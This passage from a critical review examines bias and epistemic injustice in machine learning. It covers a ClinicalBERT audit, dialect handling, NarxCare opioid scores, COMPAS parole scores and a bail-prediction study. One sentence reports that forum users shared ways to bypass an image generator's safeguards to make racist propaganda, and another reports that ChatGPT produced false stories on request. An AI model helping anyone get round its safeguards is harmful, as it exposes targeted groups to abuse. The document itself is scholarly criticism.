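At *T* = 1, the model still writes "she" 70% of the time. At *T* = 0.5 the share is 84%, and as *T* approaches zero, the model always writes "she". A reward model can exaggerate a majority preference in a similar way.

By contrast, Soetan (2026), in *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions*, claims to have found a model whose biases mostly did not come from its training data. ClinicalBERT is a language model for medical text. Its developers trained an existing model, BERT, further on notes about patients at one Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. Soetan took 98 sentences from such notes, inserted descriptions such as "Black female" or "white male", and hid one word in each. The model then gave the probability of various words in the gap. Soetan compared these probabilities with how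 often the words appeared in notes about each group.

Of 32 statistically significant differences from white men, 21 contradicted the notes. For Black patients, 12 of 15 differences did. The table gives some of the results.

| Word | Per 10,000 words in notes on white patients | Per 10,000 words in notes on Black patients | Model's probability for Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| refused | 7.75 | 15.38 | lower (women) |
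| requested | 4.49 | 8.46 | lower (both sexes) |
| agreed | 5.17 | 5.38 | lower (both sexes) |
| agitated | 4.38 | 4.62 | lower (both sexes) |
| presented | 41.91 | 50.77 | higher (women) |

Soetan counts every difference that contradicts the notes as bias amplification, though the usual definition covers only a larger difference in the same direction. The notes used "refused" about twice as often for Black patients as for white patients, while the model made the word less likely for Black women, which is a reversal. A reversal can also do harm, and Soetan argues that low probabilities for "requested", "agreed" and "declined" present Black patients as passive. But "refused" and "agitated" often describe a patient as difficult, so reversing the pattern for those words may improve on the notes.

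The evidence for reversal is also weak. The steps between the published word rates imply that Soetan's counts come from only about 2,400 words of notes on Hispanic patients and 2,100 on Asian patients. If so, the rate of 4.17 per 10,000 for "agitated" among Hispanic patients represents a single occurrence. The paper lists only 17 of its significant results individually, and 16 of these can be checked against its word rates. Thirteen go in the opposite direction to the word rates, but seven of those would match if a word had appeared once more or once less. The paper also gives two sets of rates for "compliance", which differ on whether the word is more common in notes on white or on Black patients.

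Even larger samples would not show that the model generated these biases itself. BERT had learned from other text before it saw any hospital notes, and could have picked up the associations there. The two measurements also concern different things. The word rates cover all notes about Black patients, where most sentences presumably don't mention race, while the model was responding to the word "Black" in a sentence. Soetan acknowledges that such descriptions may be rare in the notes and that the rates ignore context.

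The ClinicalBERT audit therefore shows that a model's associations can differ from simple word counts in one of its sources, but not that those associations originated in the model. A better test would resemble the admissions experiment, in which the researchers knew the bias because they had added it. Researchers could train the same small model on several collections of text, each containing a known pattern at a different strength, and measure how strongly the pattern appeared in each trained model.

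### Four kinds of injustice in generated text

Philosophers have tried to say when such output wrongs someone as a knower. Kay and colleagues distinguish four forms of what they call generative epistemic injustice and give an example of each from a real system.

In amplified testimonial injustice, a model repeats prejudiced accounts from its training text and so discredits the people they describe. Kay and colleagues cite tests by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. In January 2023, ChatGPT running GPT-3.5 produced 80 of 100 false stories, and in March GPT-4 produced all 100. One story claimed that grieving parents of children shot at a school in Parkland, Florida, were paid actors. It discredits the parents as witnesses to their own loss, so it fits Fricker's concept of testimonial injustice well. Because the testers asked for the false stories, the results show that the models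 could produce them but do not measure how often they would discredit anyone unprompted.

Manipulative testimonial injustice requires a person with bad intentions. Users of the forum 4chan shared instructions for bypassing the safeguards on Microsoft's image generator and used it to make racist and antisemitic propaganda. Kay and colleagues also include in this category false claims that real evidence is fake, such as a congressional candidate's assertion that the video of George Floyd's murder was a deepfake. Fricker's account treats deliberate deception as a different wrong from testimonial injustice, but people who believe the deception may sincerely misjudge the victim, who loses credibility either way.

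The third form, generative hermeneutical ignorance, occurs when a model misrepresents people because it lacks the concepts to understand their experience. The example is a series of pictures, made with the image generator Midjourney, that show groups from different periods of history posing for selfies. Native Americans, Japanese warriors, and Aztecs standing beside Spanish conquistadors all have the same broad smile, which a blogger identified as modern and American. The example is vivid, but it comes from one person's slideshow. To study the problem, researchers would have to compare many generated pictures with historical photographs and check whether the prompts had asked for cheerful selfies.

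Hermeneutical access injustice means that some groups get worse information than others. Kay and colleagues describe a study by Kazenwadel and Steinert (2023), who asked GPT-3.5 in different languages about the death tolls of particular airstrikes. For a Turkish strike on alleged Kurdish militants, the average figure was lower in Turkish than in Kurmanji, a Kurdish language. For Israeli airstrikes, it was lower in Hebrew than in Arabic, and in one case the model was more likely to deny in Hebrew that the strike had happened.

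This is the best measured of the four examples, though it seems to belong under a different heading. Readers of Turkish and Hebrew, the languages of the more powerful side in each conflict, received the lower figures. The Kurdish and Palestinian victims were harmed because others heard less about their deaths, which is closer to a loss of credibility than to a loss of access. A second example, from a study of speech recognition, fits the definition better. African American users had trouble controlling devices by voice unless they changed how they spoke.

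The categories help separate causes that need different responses. A filter on harmful requests might stop the forum users, but it would not stop a model from giving different death tolls depending on the language of the question. The categories are less useful for judging how common or serious each problem is, because each is based on one or two cases from systems that companies have since replaced.

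### The erasure of concepts

Mollema adds a fifth form, generative hermeneutical erasure, and defines it as an injustice to people's shared ability to make sense of the world that occurs when language models suppress differences between cultures' concepts and ways of knowing. Unlike the women in Fricker's example, who before the 1970s lacked a concept they needed, a community affected by this erasure already has its concepts but gradually loses them as its members come to rely on systems that explain everything in other terms.

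The main example concerns the Akan people of Ghana. Their concepts include *okra*, which gives life to the body, *mogya*, blood as the social nature of a person, and *ntoro*, a spiritual inheritance from the father. In July 2025 Mollema asked ChatGPT questions such as what gives life to the body and how fatherhood shapes children. None of the answers used the Akan concepts. Mollema accepts that ChatGPT could define the words if asked, but argues that it would never by default use them to explain anything.

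This is weak evidence because most people who ask in English what gives life to the body are not Akan and would be puzzled by an answer in terms of *okra*. A fairer test would be to ask the questions in Twi, an Akan language, or have the user mention being Akan, and then compare the model's answers with those of Akan speakers. Many Akan speakers might also give a biological answer.

Mollema considers the objection that cultures share so much that a model trained mainly on Western text would still serve others well. Everyone, for instance, takes an umbrella when it looks like rain. Mollema replies that shared knowledge is safe because it is common in the training text, while knowledge unique to one culture is rare there and most at risk. This seems right about the risk, but Mollema offers no measurements of whether communities actually lose concepts over many years.

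*AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* (2026) reports that ChatGPT often reverts to American conventions even when a user has asked it to keep to British English. The problem is therefore not limited to the defaults models use when they know nothing about the user. Scarcity of text can't be the only reason, since British English has its own dictionaries and an enormous literature. The review also reports that models reasoned less well when researchers gave them equivalent problems in African American English.

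Models can also go wrong when asked to imitate a dialect. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier studies which found that models' imitations of African American English were often ungrammatical and reinforced stereotypes. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) reports that African American users described AI writing tools as alienating both when the tools failed to recognise the dialect and when they imitated it. Speakers of the dialect therefore do not always want models to use it more, and some have said they would like to choose when a model uses it.

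These studies concern grammar and vocabulary, and a person can express an Akan idea in standard English, but the studies still bear on whether "erasure" is the right word. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* measured how a model's internal activity differed between dialect and standard versions of the same text, then added that difference while the model ran. Without retraining, the six models chose the continuation that matched the dialect 18 to 24 percentage points more often. Three native speakers, who did not know which version was which, judged the adjusted text the better match in 73% of cases and the original in 10%. The models had evidently learned more of the dialect than they normally used, so in this case at least, training had suppressed the dialect without erasing it.

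## When a score is believed over a person

A model's output does harm only when a person or an institution acts on it, and how they act depends on how much authority the institution gives it. A hospital may display a risk score beside every patient's name, a state may require doctors to look the score up, and the authorities may take legal action against doctors who prescribe too much. Doctors then take a personal risk if they override a high score and have an official reason for their decision if they follow it. If the patient disputes the score, the doctor has to decide which to believe, as the jury had to decide between conflicting witnesses in Tom Robinson's trial.

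### Opioid risk scores

American states run prescription drug monitoring programs, databases of the opioids and other controlled drugs that outpatients receive. Federal agencies encouraged states to set them up in response to the opioid epidemic, and doctors, pharmacists and law enforcement can look up individual patients, according to *A call for better validation of opioid overdose risk algorithms* (2023). In 2021, 106,699 Americans died of drug overdoses, most involving an opioid.

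*The Rise of Clinical Decision Support Algorithms in Pain Management 2009–2024* (2025) reports that 52 of the 54 American programs have adopted NarxCare, a commercial platform from Bamboo Health that turns these records into scores. Each patient gets separate scores for the risk of misusing opioids, sedatives and stimulants, and a composite score for the risk of a fatal overdose.

The overdose score runs from 0, for someone who has never had such prescriptions, to 999. *Exploration of Overdose Risk Score and Postoperative Complications and Health Care Use*, a study of patients having knee replacements, lists the inputs as past and current use of the three types of drug, the doses, overlapping prescriptions, and the numbers of prescribers and pharmacies. The philosopher Giorgia Pozzi (2023), in *Testimonial injustice in medical machine learning*, adds criminal history and traumatic experiences,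 following the legal scholar Jennifer Oliva. Bamboo Health won't disclose the details, so outsiders can't easily tell which list is right. If criminal history counts, heavier policing of a group would raise its members' scores.

Some inputs also depend on how other doctors have treated the patient. Someone whose doctor retires or stops prescribing has to find another, which raises the number of prescribers and may raise the score. The next doctor could then mistake the higher score for a sign of misuse, even if it rose because the previous doctor was cautious and refused to prescribe.

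The knee study calls the score a reliable reflection of a patient's overall consumption of prescription drugs. That may be true, but it doesn't show that the score predicts overdoses. The 2023 call for validation notes that researchers have validated few tools for estimating overdose risk, although NarxCare and a similar tool for military veterans are used across the country. Drug Policy Facts' *Clinical Decision Support Tools and Pain Management* quotes a paper saying that NarxCare entered clinical care without rigorous external validation, public data sharing or regulatory approval.

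Because NarxCare's algorithm is secret, *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring* (2026) tries to approximate it. The paper builds features from NarxCare's documentation and trains its own models on insurance data and California's prescription database. The California data did not record who had an opioid use disorder, so the paper uses treatment for the disorder as a proxy, which counts anyone who never got treatment as not having it. Such a reconstruction can show how well these kinds of inputs predict harm, but it can't validate the weights that Bamboo Health uses.

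A 2023 petition asked the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to declare NarxCare a misbranded medical device and take it off the market. Axios reported in *FDA weighs when software becomes a medical device* (2023) that Bamboo Health said NarxCare was exempt from FDA regulation because it made no clinical recommendations and only helped providers decide. Inside Health Policy reports that the FDA refused a request to recall opioid-risk software, saying it could not take enforcement action in response to a citizen petition. The agency did promise to investigate.

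The rules have since become less clear. In 2022, FDA guidance said that software giving a risk score for a specific disease did not meet one of the conditions for exemption. The FDA deleted that statement in January 2026, according to FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026). The new guidance warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice, as the law firm AGG notes in *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*. If doctors rely too much on a score, whether the company calls it an aid or a recommendation makes little practical difference.

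### The score and the patient's word

In July 2020, an American hospital discharged a woman called Kathryn while her health was still precarious. A doctor told her she probably didn't realise how high some of her risk scores were. Pharmacies turned her away too. She knew she had never misused drugs, but saying so did not help.

Pozzi considers this testimonial injustice. Chronic pain, unlike a broken bone, often has no visible cause, so a doctor has to judge whether the patient is believable. People make such judgments using what Fricker calls markers of trustworthiness. In seventeenth-century England, being a gentleman was such a marker, although it was no evidence of honesty. Pozzi argues that doctors now treat a low opioid score as a marker of trustworthiness and a high one as a reason for distrust.

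Pozzi cites a study by Leichtling and colleagues (2017) as evidence that doctors do this. Clinicians in the study said they declined to prescribe to new patients with worrying database profiles, except for acute conditions they could verify. That is close to what happened to Kathryn. But a profile can be worrying because of the prescriptions it lists, so the study does not show how much a score adds to doctors' reluctance to prescribe.

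Pozzi also objects that a score comes from correlations in a population, and that doctors can't legitimately apply it to an individual without considering that person's situation. The qualification is important, because most medical tests also rest on evidence about groups. How a doctor should combine a score with a patient's account can be written in terms of odds:

odds(misuse | score, account) = odds(misuse) × P(score | misuse)/P(score | no misuse) × P(account | misuse)/P(account | no misuse)

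This assumes that the score and the patient's account are independent among patients who misuse opioids, and also among those who don't. Suppose 3% of a clinic's patients misuse opioids, and a high score flags 80% of them and 15% of everyone else. Then only about 14% of flagged patients misuse opioids, and about six in seven do not.

Suppose a flagged patient explains that her four prescribers all work at the same surgery, and that such an explanation is five times as common among patients who do not misuse opioids. Her chance of misuse falls to about 3%, where it was before the doctor saw the score. A doctor who stops listening once the score appears in effect treats the explanation as equally common in both groups, and therefore worthless as evidence. This is a credibility deficit even if the score is as accurate as the company believes.

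A bare denial is different, because nearly everyone would deny misuse, so the ratio really is close to 1. Pozzi accepts that doctors need not take patients at their word and may disbelieve them for good reasons.

Doctors might also treat patients worse without a score. *Evaluating the validity and performance of a modifiable prediction model* (2026) describes how national guidelines from 2016 led to blanket limits on opioid prescriptions for new patients, and to concern that doctors were undertreating pain. A well-tested model could help doctors make exceptions to such limits, but they would have to combine its predictions with their own judgment, including their judgment of the patient's account.

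### A parole decision that nobody could check

COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, is a program that American courts and prisons use to estimate the risk that someone will reoffend. It calculates a score from records and a survey completed partly by the person and partly by an evaluator. Its developer treats the weight of each answer as a trade secret.

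The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler reported in 2017 on Glenn Rodriguez, a prisoner in New York with an exemplary record of rehabilitation. The parole board refused to release him, citing his COMPAS score. *Epistemic Injustice and Data Science Technologies* (Symons and Alvarado, 2022) analyses the attempt to challenge that score. Rodriguez compared his survey answers and score with those of other prisoners and concluded that one question had probably raised his score disproportionately. His supervisor agreed and wrote to the prison system and the people in charge of COMPAS, urging them to reassess the score, but nothing changed.

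Rodriguez's method was sound but limited. Suppose that a score is a weighted sum of the answers, and that two prisoners differ only on question *k*. Then

score₁ − score₂ = *w*ₖ(*x*₁ₖ − *x*₂ₖ)

where *w*ₖ is the question's weight and the *x* terms are the two answers. If the scores are 8 and 3, that answer accounts for the whole five points. But if the prisoners also differ on a second question, the comparison gives only the combined effect of both, and few prisoners will match on nearly every item of a long survey. Symons and Alvarado themselves say that, without access to the algorithm, they can't judge whether the disputed question was to blame.

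Rodriguez had no easy legal way to find out. People who want evidence that someone else holds must usually show that it is likely to be relevant. If it is privileged, they often have to convince a judge that it could be necessary to their case, which is hard when they have never seen it.

COMPAS may still have been accurate on average, but even a good model can be wrong about someone because of one bad answer. Rodriguez and the supervisor were best placed to notice the error, because Rodriguez knew what he had done and the supervisor knew him. The company could have tested the specific claim in the supervisor's letter by changing the answer and recalculating the score.

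### Can a model commit testimonial injustice?

In Fricker's account, testimonial injustice requires a hearer who doubts a speaker because of prejudice. A model like NarxCare's holds no prejudice, and it receives no testimony because its listed inputs include nothing that patients say about themselves. Kathryn may therefore have suffered an ordinary error, like a patient whose blood sample was mixed up with someone else's at a laboratory.

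One could reply that the doctor, as the hearer, commits the injustice. But a doctor who sincerely trusts a bad score may be as innocent as the ethicist in Fricker's example of an honest mistake. Pozzi avoids this difficulty by using a broader definition than Fricker's, in which disbelief for any invalid reason counts and prejudice is only one example.

Prejudice may also be involved, because people with addictions face stigma. A doctor who sees an odd blood result will normally ask the patient about it and perhaps repeat the test. If the same doctor doesn't ask about an odd opioid score, the most likely explanations are lack of time, fear of the authorities, and a belief that people with addictions lie. Only that belief is a prejudice in Fricker's sense.

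Pozzi also places the injustice in the institution, drawing on Anderson's structural form of testimonial injustice. Colleagues can notice and correct a prejudiced doctor's mistake, but if every doctor sees the same score, a second opinion is no longer independent of the first. *From ethics to epistemology and back again* (Pozzi and Durán, 2024) adds that the doctors lose authority too, because they can't tell whether the score reflects a real risk or an irrelevant correlation.

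Symons and Alvarado put more of the blame on the technology. They compare it to a loaded gun that someone brings into a bar fight. The gun changes how much harm the fight can do, even though it didn't start the fight. In their view, data science adds opacity to an unequal institution, and this opacity leaves people unable to challenge a decision.

Symons and Alvarado's other main example involves no disadvantaged group. A university dean has to decide whether to make an offer to keep an art historian. Her department head says losing her would hurt the university, but commercial software that relies on measures such as citation counts predicts no effect on the university's reputation, and the dean believes the software. Citations are a poor measure of quality in art history, and such software often misses exhibition catalogues. Symons and Alvarado ask readers to imagine, in place of the software,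 a consultant who knows nothing about art history but has a checklist and a calculator. Believing the consultant over the department head would obviously be a mistake, and they consider it a mild testimonial injustice too, because the department head is the dean's subordinate.

The comparison exposes undeserved trust in software well, but it is less successful at showing an injustice in Fricker's sense, since the dean might have ignored an equally expert superior for the same reason. Symons and Alvarado also accept that if the software were the better judge, the department head should defer to it and would not be wronged.

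The argument that a model hears no testimony is weaker for language models, which can read a person's own words. In Törnberg's experiment with names, 17 of the 19 models gave higher ratings for intelligence when a text contained Asian names, but 18 gave lower ratings for confidence. If an office used such a model to assess complaints, the model would do part of the hearer's job, and the complainant's name could affect the result. A person whose complaint was marked down would be affected in the same way whether the model was prejudiced or only behaved as if it were, though the distinction matters for blaming the model.

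For both Kathryn and Rodriguez, the institution's failure to listen is easier to call testimonial injustice than the calculation of the score is. A high score caused by a clerical error is not yet an injustice in Fricker's sense. But a clinic or prison with no way to accept a correction has decided in advance that people's knowledge of their own lives will not count. This is much like the pre-emptive silencing of Duwayne Brooks, except that the institution does it to everyone with a bad score.

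### Two objections to Pozzi

The *Journal of Medical Ethics* published commentaries on Pozzi's article, two of them critical. Gillett (2023), writing from the perspective of psychiatry under the same main title, objects that Pozzi risks idealising medicine without machine learning, since psychiatrists disbelieved patients long before they had risk scores.

In the reply *Further remarks on testimonial injustice in medical machine learning* (2023), also included in the dissertation *Machine Learning-Induced Epistemic Injustice in Medicine and Healthcare* (2024), Pozzi agrees that doctors often disbelieve patients unjustly even without software, but argues that a flawed score differs in two ways. It spreads the same error much more widely, and doctors who have to use it may lack the independent information they need to justify a decision that contradicts it.

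These are good reasons to think that scores can make the problem worse, but they do not show that scores have done so overall. Showing that would require comparing how often doctors wrongly refused treatment before and after they began using scores, or with and without scores.

The other critic, Nguyen, thinks automation bias is the core of the problem. The problem would then be partly a matter of training, since doctors could learn what the software can't do. Pozzi answers that even a sceptical doctor would find it extremely hard to go against a score, because the law requires doctors to observe the system's recommendations.

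The original article described a weaker legal duty. It reported that thirteen states required healthcare workers to consult the databases, while in others doctors checked them only in suspicious cases. Having to consult a record doesn't oblige a doctor to follow a score, but fear of prosecution could make doctors act as if it did, and training would do little about that. Pozzi's general point therefore still holds, though changing doctors' legal risk might help more than changing the model.

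### Procedural fairness and being believed

Hull's claim that epistemic injustice explains such cases better than procedural unfairness depends on how procedural fairness is defined. If it only means applying the same rule to everyone, COMPAS could meet that standard and still leave Rodriguez unable to correct his score. But lawyers also include a person's right to see the evidence and answer it. Under that definition, procedural unfairness explains most of what was wrong with the parole decision, without the concept of epistemic injustice.

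When a person is disbelieved but loses nothing else, epistemic injustice better explains what is wrong. Symons and Alvarado take an example from the television comedy *Everybody Hates Chris*. A teacher at a mostly white school assumes that Chris, who is Black, doesn't know his father, and applies on his behalf for a scholarship for children of single parents who rent. When he tells her that he lives with both parents in a house they own, she answers, "Sure you do." He gets extra help and might get the money, but she has still refused to believe him about his own family.

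A risk score can have the same effect. A clinic might wrongly classify someone as addicted and respond with more appointments and kinder treatment, while staff stop believing what the patient says about the drugs. An audit that measured only who received care would count this patient as having benefited.

### People who cannot learn how they were classified

Rodriguez knew that he had a score and could compare it with other prisoners' scores. Many people don't know that they have a score and can't compare it with anyone else's. Pozzi cites reports of patients who were refused medication and didn't know that an automated system had contributed to the refusal. In *Algorithmic profiling as a source of hermeneutical injustice*, Silvia Milano and Carina Prunkl describe people who know that a system has profiled them but can't see the profile, or who can see it but can't make sense of it.

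They argue that isolation makes this worse. People in a seminar room know what the others have heard, but someone looking at online advertisements usually doesn't know what anyone else is seeing. One of their examples is a 2015 study by Datta and colleagues, which found that setting a Google user's gender to female reduced the number of advertisements for high-paying jobs. A woman who saw only advertisements for low-paid jobs would have had little reason to suspect that her gender was the cause.

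One person can infer little about discrimination from the job advertisements she sees. Suppose that 20% of the job advertisements shown to men and 10% of those shown to women are for high-paying jobs. Among ten advertisements, a woman has about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of seeing no high-paying jobs, and a man has about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰). A woman who sees none can't tell discrimination from bad luck. A few hundred people of each sex who pooled their results would see the difference clearly.

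Milano and Prunkl consider this a form of hermeneutical injustice. They point out that someone may have a concept and still be unable to apply it to their own case. A rejected job applicant may know what sex discrimination is but accept an employer's plausible explanation that she lacked some qualification. In both the advertising study and the hospital algorithm that used cost as a proxy for need, researchers, not the people affected, discovered the problem.

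This extends Fricker's concept considerably, because the job applicant lacks only evidence, which the employer or a software company may hold. The same is true of Rodriguez, whose difficulty Symons and Alvarado also call hermeneutical. Access to the records would help people in this position more than a new concept would.

Milano and Prunkl's account fits better where the categories are unfamiliar. Some systems group people by patterns of behaviour that match no recognised social group. Members of such a group have no name for what they share, so they could suffer the same disadvantage without finding each other. Social media companies also write the categories they use to moderate posts, and the users most affected have little chance to change them.

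### How far people defer to a machine

People do not always defer to algorithms. Pozzi cites Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), who report that people prefer algorithmic to human judgment, a tendency they call "algorithm appreciation". The hospital doctors who could have corrected a biased cost score barely did. But many Colombian police captains overrode an algorithm that would have improved their decisions. The captains risked only a smaller payment by ignoring the advice, while an American doctor who ignores an opioid score may fear an investigation.

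Researchers can measure deference by asking for a judgment before and after people see the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a doctor first puts the risk of misuse at 10%, sees a score that implies 50% and settles on 40%, the doctor has given the score a weight of 0.75. The right weight depends on how accurate the doctor and the score are, so a high weight is not necessarily a mistake. To find out whether the doctor had also absorbed a bias in the score, researchers could take the score away and compare the doctor's later judgments with those of doctors who had never seen it.

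People can give less weight to a biased system only if they notice the bias. *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* tested whether they do, in three online experiments with 769 people and a prototype that recognised emotions in faces. Showing users that the training data were unrepresentative did little to alert them. They judged mainly by whether the system performed worse for one race. Penn State reports that most users missed the bias in the data unless they belonged to the group it portrayed negatively. A doctor or parole board member may therefore fail to notice bias against someone from a different group.

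How much people trust a system may also depend on whose knowledge they think it contains. In *The Perceived Whiteness of Artificial Intelligence*, Gamez-Djokic and Waytz (2026) asked 459 American adults, drawn equally from four racial groups, which race they associated with each of six technologies, including a chatbot and a machine learning algorithm. On average, participants chose "White" from a list of options for 72% of the technologies. The list may have encouraged people to name a race, so the researchers gave another 465 people a blank text box instead. These participants named a race for 75% of the technologies, and 71% of those answers were "White".

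The same research linked this association to greater trust in AI recommendations. Dolan (2026) reports in *People project a specific racial identity onto artificial intelligence, study finds* that people also gave less intellectually demanding work to systems described as trained on data from Black and Latino adults than to identical systems described as trained on data from white adults or from unspecified people. A likely explanation is that participants gave the systems the credibility deficit they would have given the people. A reasonable concern that data from only some groups would be too narrow is a less likely explanation, because it would apply equally to a system trained only on data from white adults.

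Other experiments show that the effect depends on how race is presented. The University of Georgia's *Racial stereotypes vary in digital interactions* describes a study in which participants judged Black chatbots to be more competent than white or Asian ones, although many participants had reported the opposite stereotype about people. Scientific American describes an experiment in which participants chose robots for various workplaces. About half picked silver or teal robots, while those who picked robots with human skin tones tended to follow racial stereotypes about jobs.

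Chatbots with a visible race may make users think about how they come across, whereas a description of training data is less conspicuous. If the result for training data holds among professionals, hospital staff might trust a model less after being told it had been retrained on data from neglected patients, even if the retraining had improved it.

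## Does removing individual judgment remove the distortion?

Rejecting an algorithm can also do harm, because the people it would replace make mistakes too. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared experts' and simple formulas' predictions of outcomes such as whether a prisoner would violate parole. The formulas did at least as well as the experts in nearly all of them.

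One advantage of a formula over a judge is that it gives the same answer whenever it receives the same facts. A paper co-written by the economist Sendhil Mullainathan reports that different American judges treat the same type of defendant very differently, and that a single judge treats cases differently from day to day.

### The bail study

After an arrest, a judge decides whether to release the defendant or jail them until trial. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) used several hundred thousand New York City cases to test whether a model could make this decision better. New York law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court, so this was the main outcome the model predicted.

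The data include outcomes only for defendants whom judges released. Suppose that 1,000 defendants have identical files, but half of them have relatives in the courtroom. Of those with relatives present, 10% would miss court, compared with 30% of the others. If judges release only the 500 with relatives present, the recorded risk for that file will be 10%. A model trained on these records would recommend releasing all 1,000, although their average risk is 20%.

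The researchers solved this problem by comparing judges who received similar mixes of cases but differed in strictness. For example, if a lenient judge releases 900 of 1,000 defendants and a stricter one releases 800 of 1,000, the model picks the 100 riskiest of the lenient judge's 900, and the researchers treat them as jailed. They can then compare the remaining 800 with the stricter judge's 800, because they know what everyone in both groups did after release.

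Judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the model ranked in the riskiest 1%, and more than half of those released missed court. In one simulation, following the model's ranking reduced missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced the jailing rate by up to 41.9% without increasing missed dates. Kleinberg and colleagues found it possible to make these gains while also reducing racial disparities.

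A model trained to predict the judges' own decisions also did better than the judges. Judges can see things that aren't in the file, such as how a defendant behaves in court. This information could have improved their decisions, but on average it seems to have made them worse.

These are strong results, and missed hearings are a better target than rearrests because they don't depend on where police patrol. But the study was a simulation, and no judge had to follow the model. Algorithms can also inform recommendations as well as provide predictions, according to an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. Someone has to decide which risks should lead to a recommendation of jail.

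Another argument for algorithms is that researchers can examine them in ways they can't examine a mind. No judge can decide the same case again with only the defendant's race changed and no memory of the first decision, but a researcher can run a program thousands of times. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) add in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that discrimination may be easier to detect and remove when one algorithm determines the outcomes than when many interact. The audits of the hospital cost algorithm and the admissions models support this. But the argument depends on the owner allowing access, and the companies behind COMPAS and NarxCare have kept important details secret.

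### Noise and bias

Suppose that several evaluators score job applicants, and that each of them deducts 2 points on average from members of one group. Their scores also vary at random from one evaluator and one day to the next, with a standard deviation of 3. For members of that group, the mean squared error of a single evaluator's score is

bias² + variance = 2² + 3² = 4 + 9 = 13

A model trained on many of these scores learns their average. With 900 scores for similar applicants, the remaining variance is 9/900, or 0.01, and the model's mean squared error is about 4. The model is much more accurate than any one evaluator, but it still deducts the same 2 points from everyone in the group. This follows from the formula for inherited label bias when the features fully reveal the group.

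How this affects an applicant depends on how close they are to the pass mark. The table shows the chance of passing when the pass mark is 11, assuming the evaluators' random errors follow a normal distribution.

| Applicant's true score | Marked-down group: one evaluator | Marked-down group: model | Other group: one evaluator | Other group: model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16% | 0% | 37% | 0% |
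| 12 | 37% | 0% | 63% | 100% |
| 14 | 63% | 100% | 84% | 100% |

The model helps strong applicants from both groups, who no longer depend on luck. But an applicant from the marked-down group with a true score of 12, who deserves to pass, goes from a 37% chance of passing to none.

The effect on the group as a whole is smaller. Suppose the two groups are the same size, their true scores have the same average and a standard deviation of 4, and an employer picks the top 20% of applicants. The marked-down group would get about 36% of the places from individual evaluators and 33% from the model. Removing the noise makes the decisions more accurate but slightly more unequal, because the random errors had been reducing the bias's effect on who was picked.

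The bail model could avoid this problem because it learned from what defendants did rather than what judges thought of them. A model trained on outcomes can correct the evaluators' bias as well as their noise, if the outcomes don't contain a similar bias. Developers of hiring and admissions programs usually don't have such outcomes to train on.

### The judgments that remain

A program that replaces the evaluators still depends on decisions by other people. Sterkenburg's *Values in Machine Learning* quotes the philosopher Justin Biddle's list of the stages at which developers have to make value judgments. They frame the problem and choose the data, then make decisions about accuracy, explainability, what counts as fair and what the program should output. Later, someone has to decide how much to disclose about the system.

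In the bail study, the question was which defendants to jail. A court could instead have asked which defendants would turn up if it sent them a reminder or paid their bus fare. The target was a missed hearing, and the label depended on which absences the court recorded as missed hearings. The model then ranked defendants by risk, but a ranking does not determine how much risk justifies jail.

That threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let *c* be the harm of jailing someone who would have come to court, and *m* the harm of releasing someone who then misses it. If a defendant's risk of missing court is *p*, jailing does less expected harm than release when

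*pm* > (1 − *p*)*c*, or *p* > *c* / (*c* + *m*)

A court that considers wrongful jailing and wrongful release equally bad should jail people whose risk is above 50%. For a court that considers wrongful jailing four times as bad, the threshold is 80%. Both courts could use the same model and data, and they could not determine which ratio is right by collecting more data.

Developers also have to choose between definitions of fairness. Johnson uses the dispute over COMPAS as an example. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed more than seven thousand of the program's scores and found that it wrongly labelled Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Later research showed that a tool generally cannot be equally accurate for two groups and also have the same false positive and false negative rates for both. The invented figures below show why.

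| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 40% | 20% |
| People with a high score | 60% | 20% |
| High scorers who reoffend | 60% | 60% |
| Low scorers who reoffend | 10% | 10% |
| High scores among people who do not reoffend | 40% | 10% |
| Low scores among people who reoffend | 10% | 40% |

A high score means the same thing in both groups, yet people in Group A who will not reoffend are four times as likely to get one. The developers can make the last two rows more equal, but a high score would then mean different things in the two groups. In practice, the 40% and 20% would come from arrest records, so they may reflect policing as well as behaviour.

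### Can an algorithm be free of values?

Johnson argues that even a perfect engineer with no personal interests could not build a useful algorithm free of social and ethical values. Any dataset is compatible with many conclusions, so every learning method needs assumptions that the data do not supply. Defenders of value-free science reply that scientists can choose these assumptions by purely epistemic standards, such as accuracy and simplicity, which are supposed to lead to truth regardless of anyone's politics.

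Johnson, drawing on the philosopher Helen Longino, answers that no one can cleanly separate epistemic standards from social ones. In 1992, for example, American regulators approved the sleeping pill Ambien with the same recommended dose for men and women. Twenty years later, researchers found that women had been getting nearly twice as much as they should. Johnson attributes the error to a preference for simple theories in a society that treated the male body as standard.

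The example is a weak argument against epistemic standards, because researchers who cared only about accuracy would have had good reason to test the dose on women. Social attitudes may explain why nobody did so sooner, but they do not make the correct dose a matter of values.

Johnson also argues that how accurate a program needs to be depends on the consequences of its errors. A program that recognises people could be good enough to switch on office lights at 70% accuracy, but a self-driving car needs one that is nearly perfect. Setting the bail threshold also requires weighing the consequences of being wrong.

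One way to avoid this conclusion would be to have programs report only probabilities and leave the decisions to people. Some philosophers object that giving a probability already means accepting a claim that could be wrong. Johnson instead points out that most machine learning programs classify cases, so an algorithm that could only report probabilities would have very limited uses. A judge given a probability can at least see that there is still a decision to make, though many judges will defer to the score anyway.

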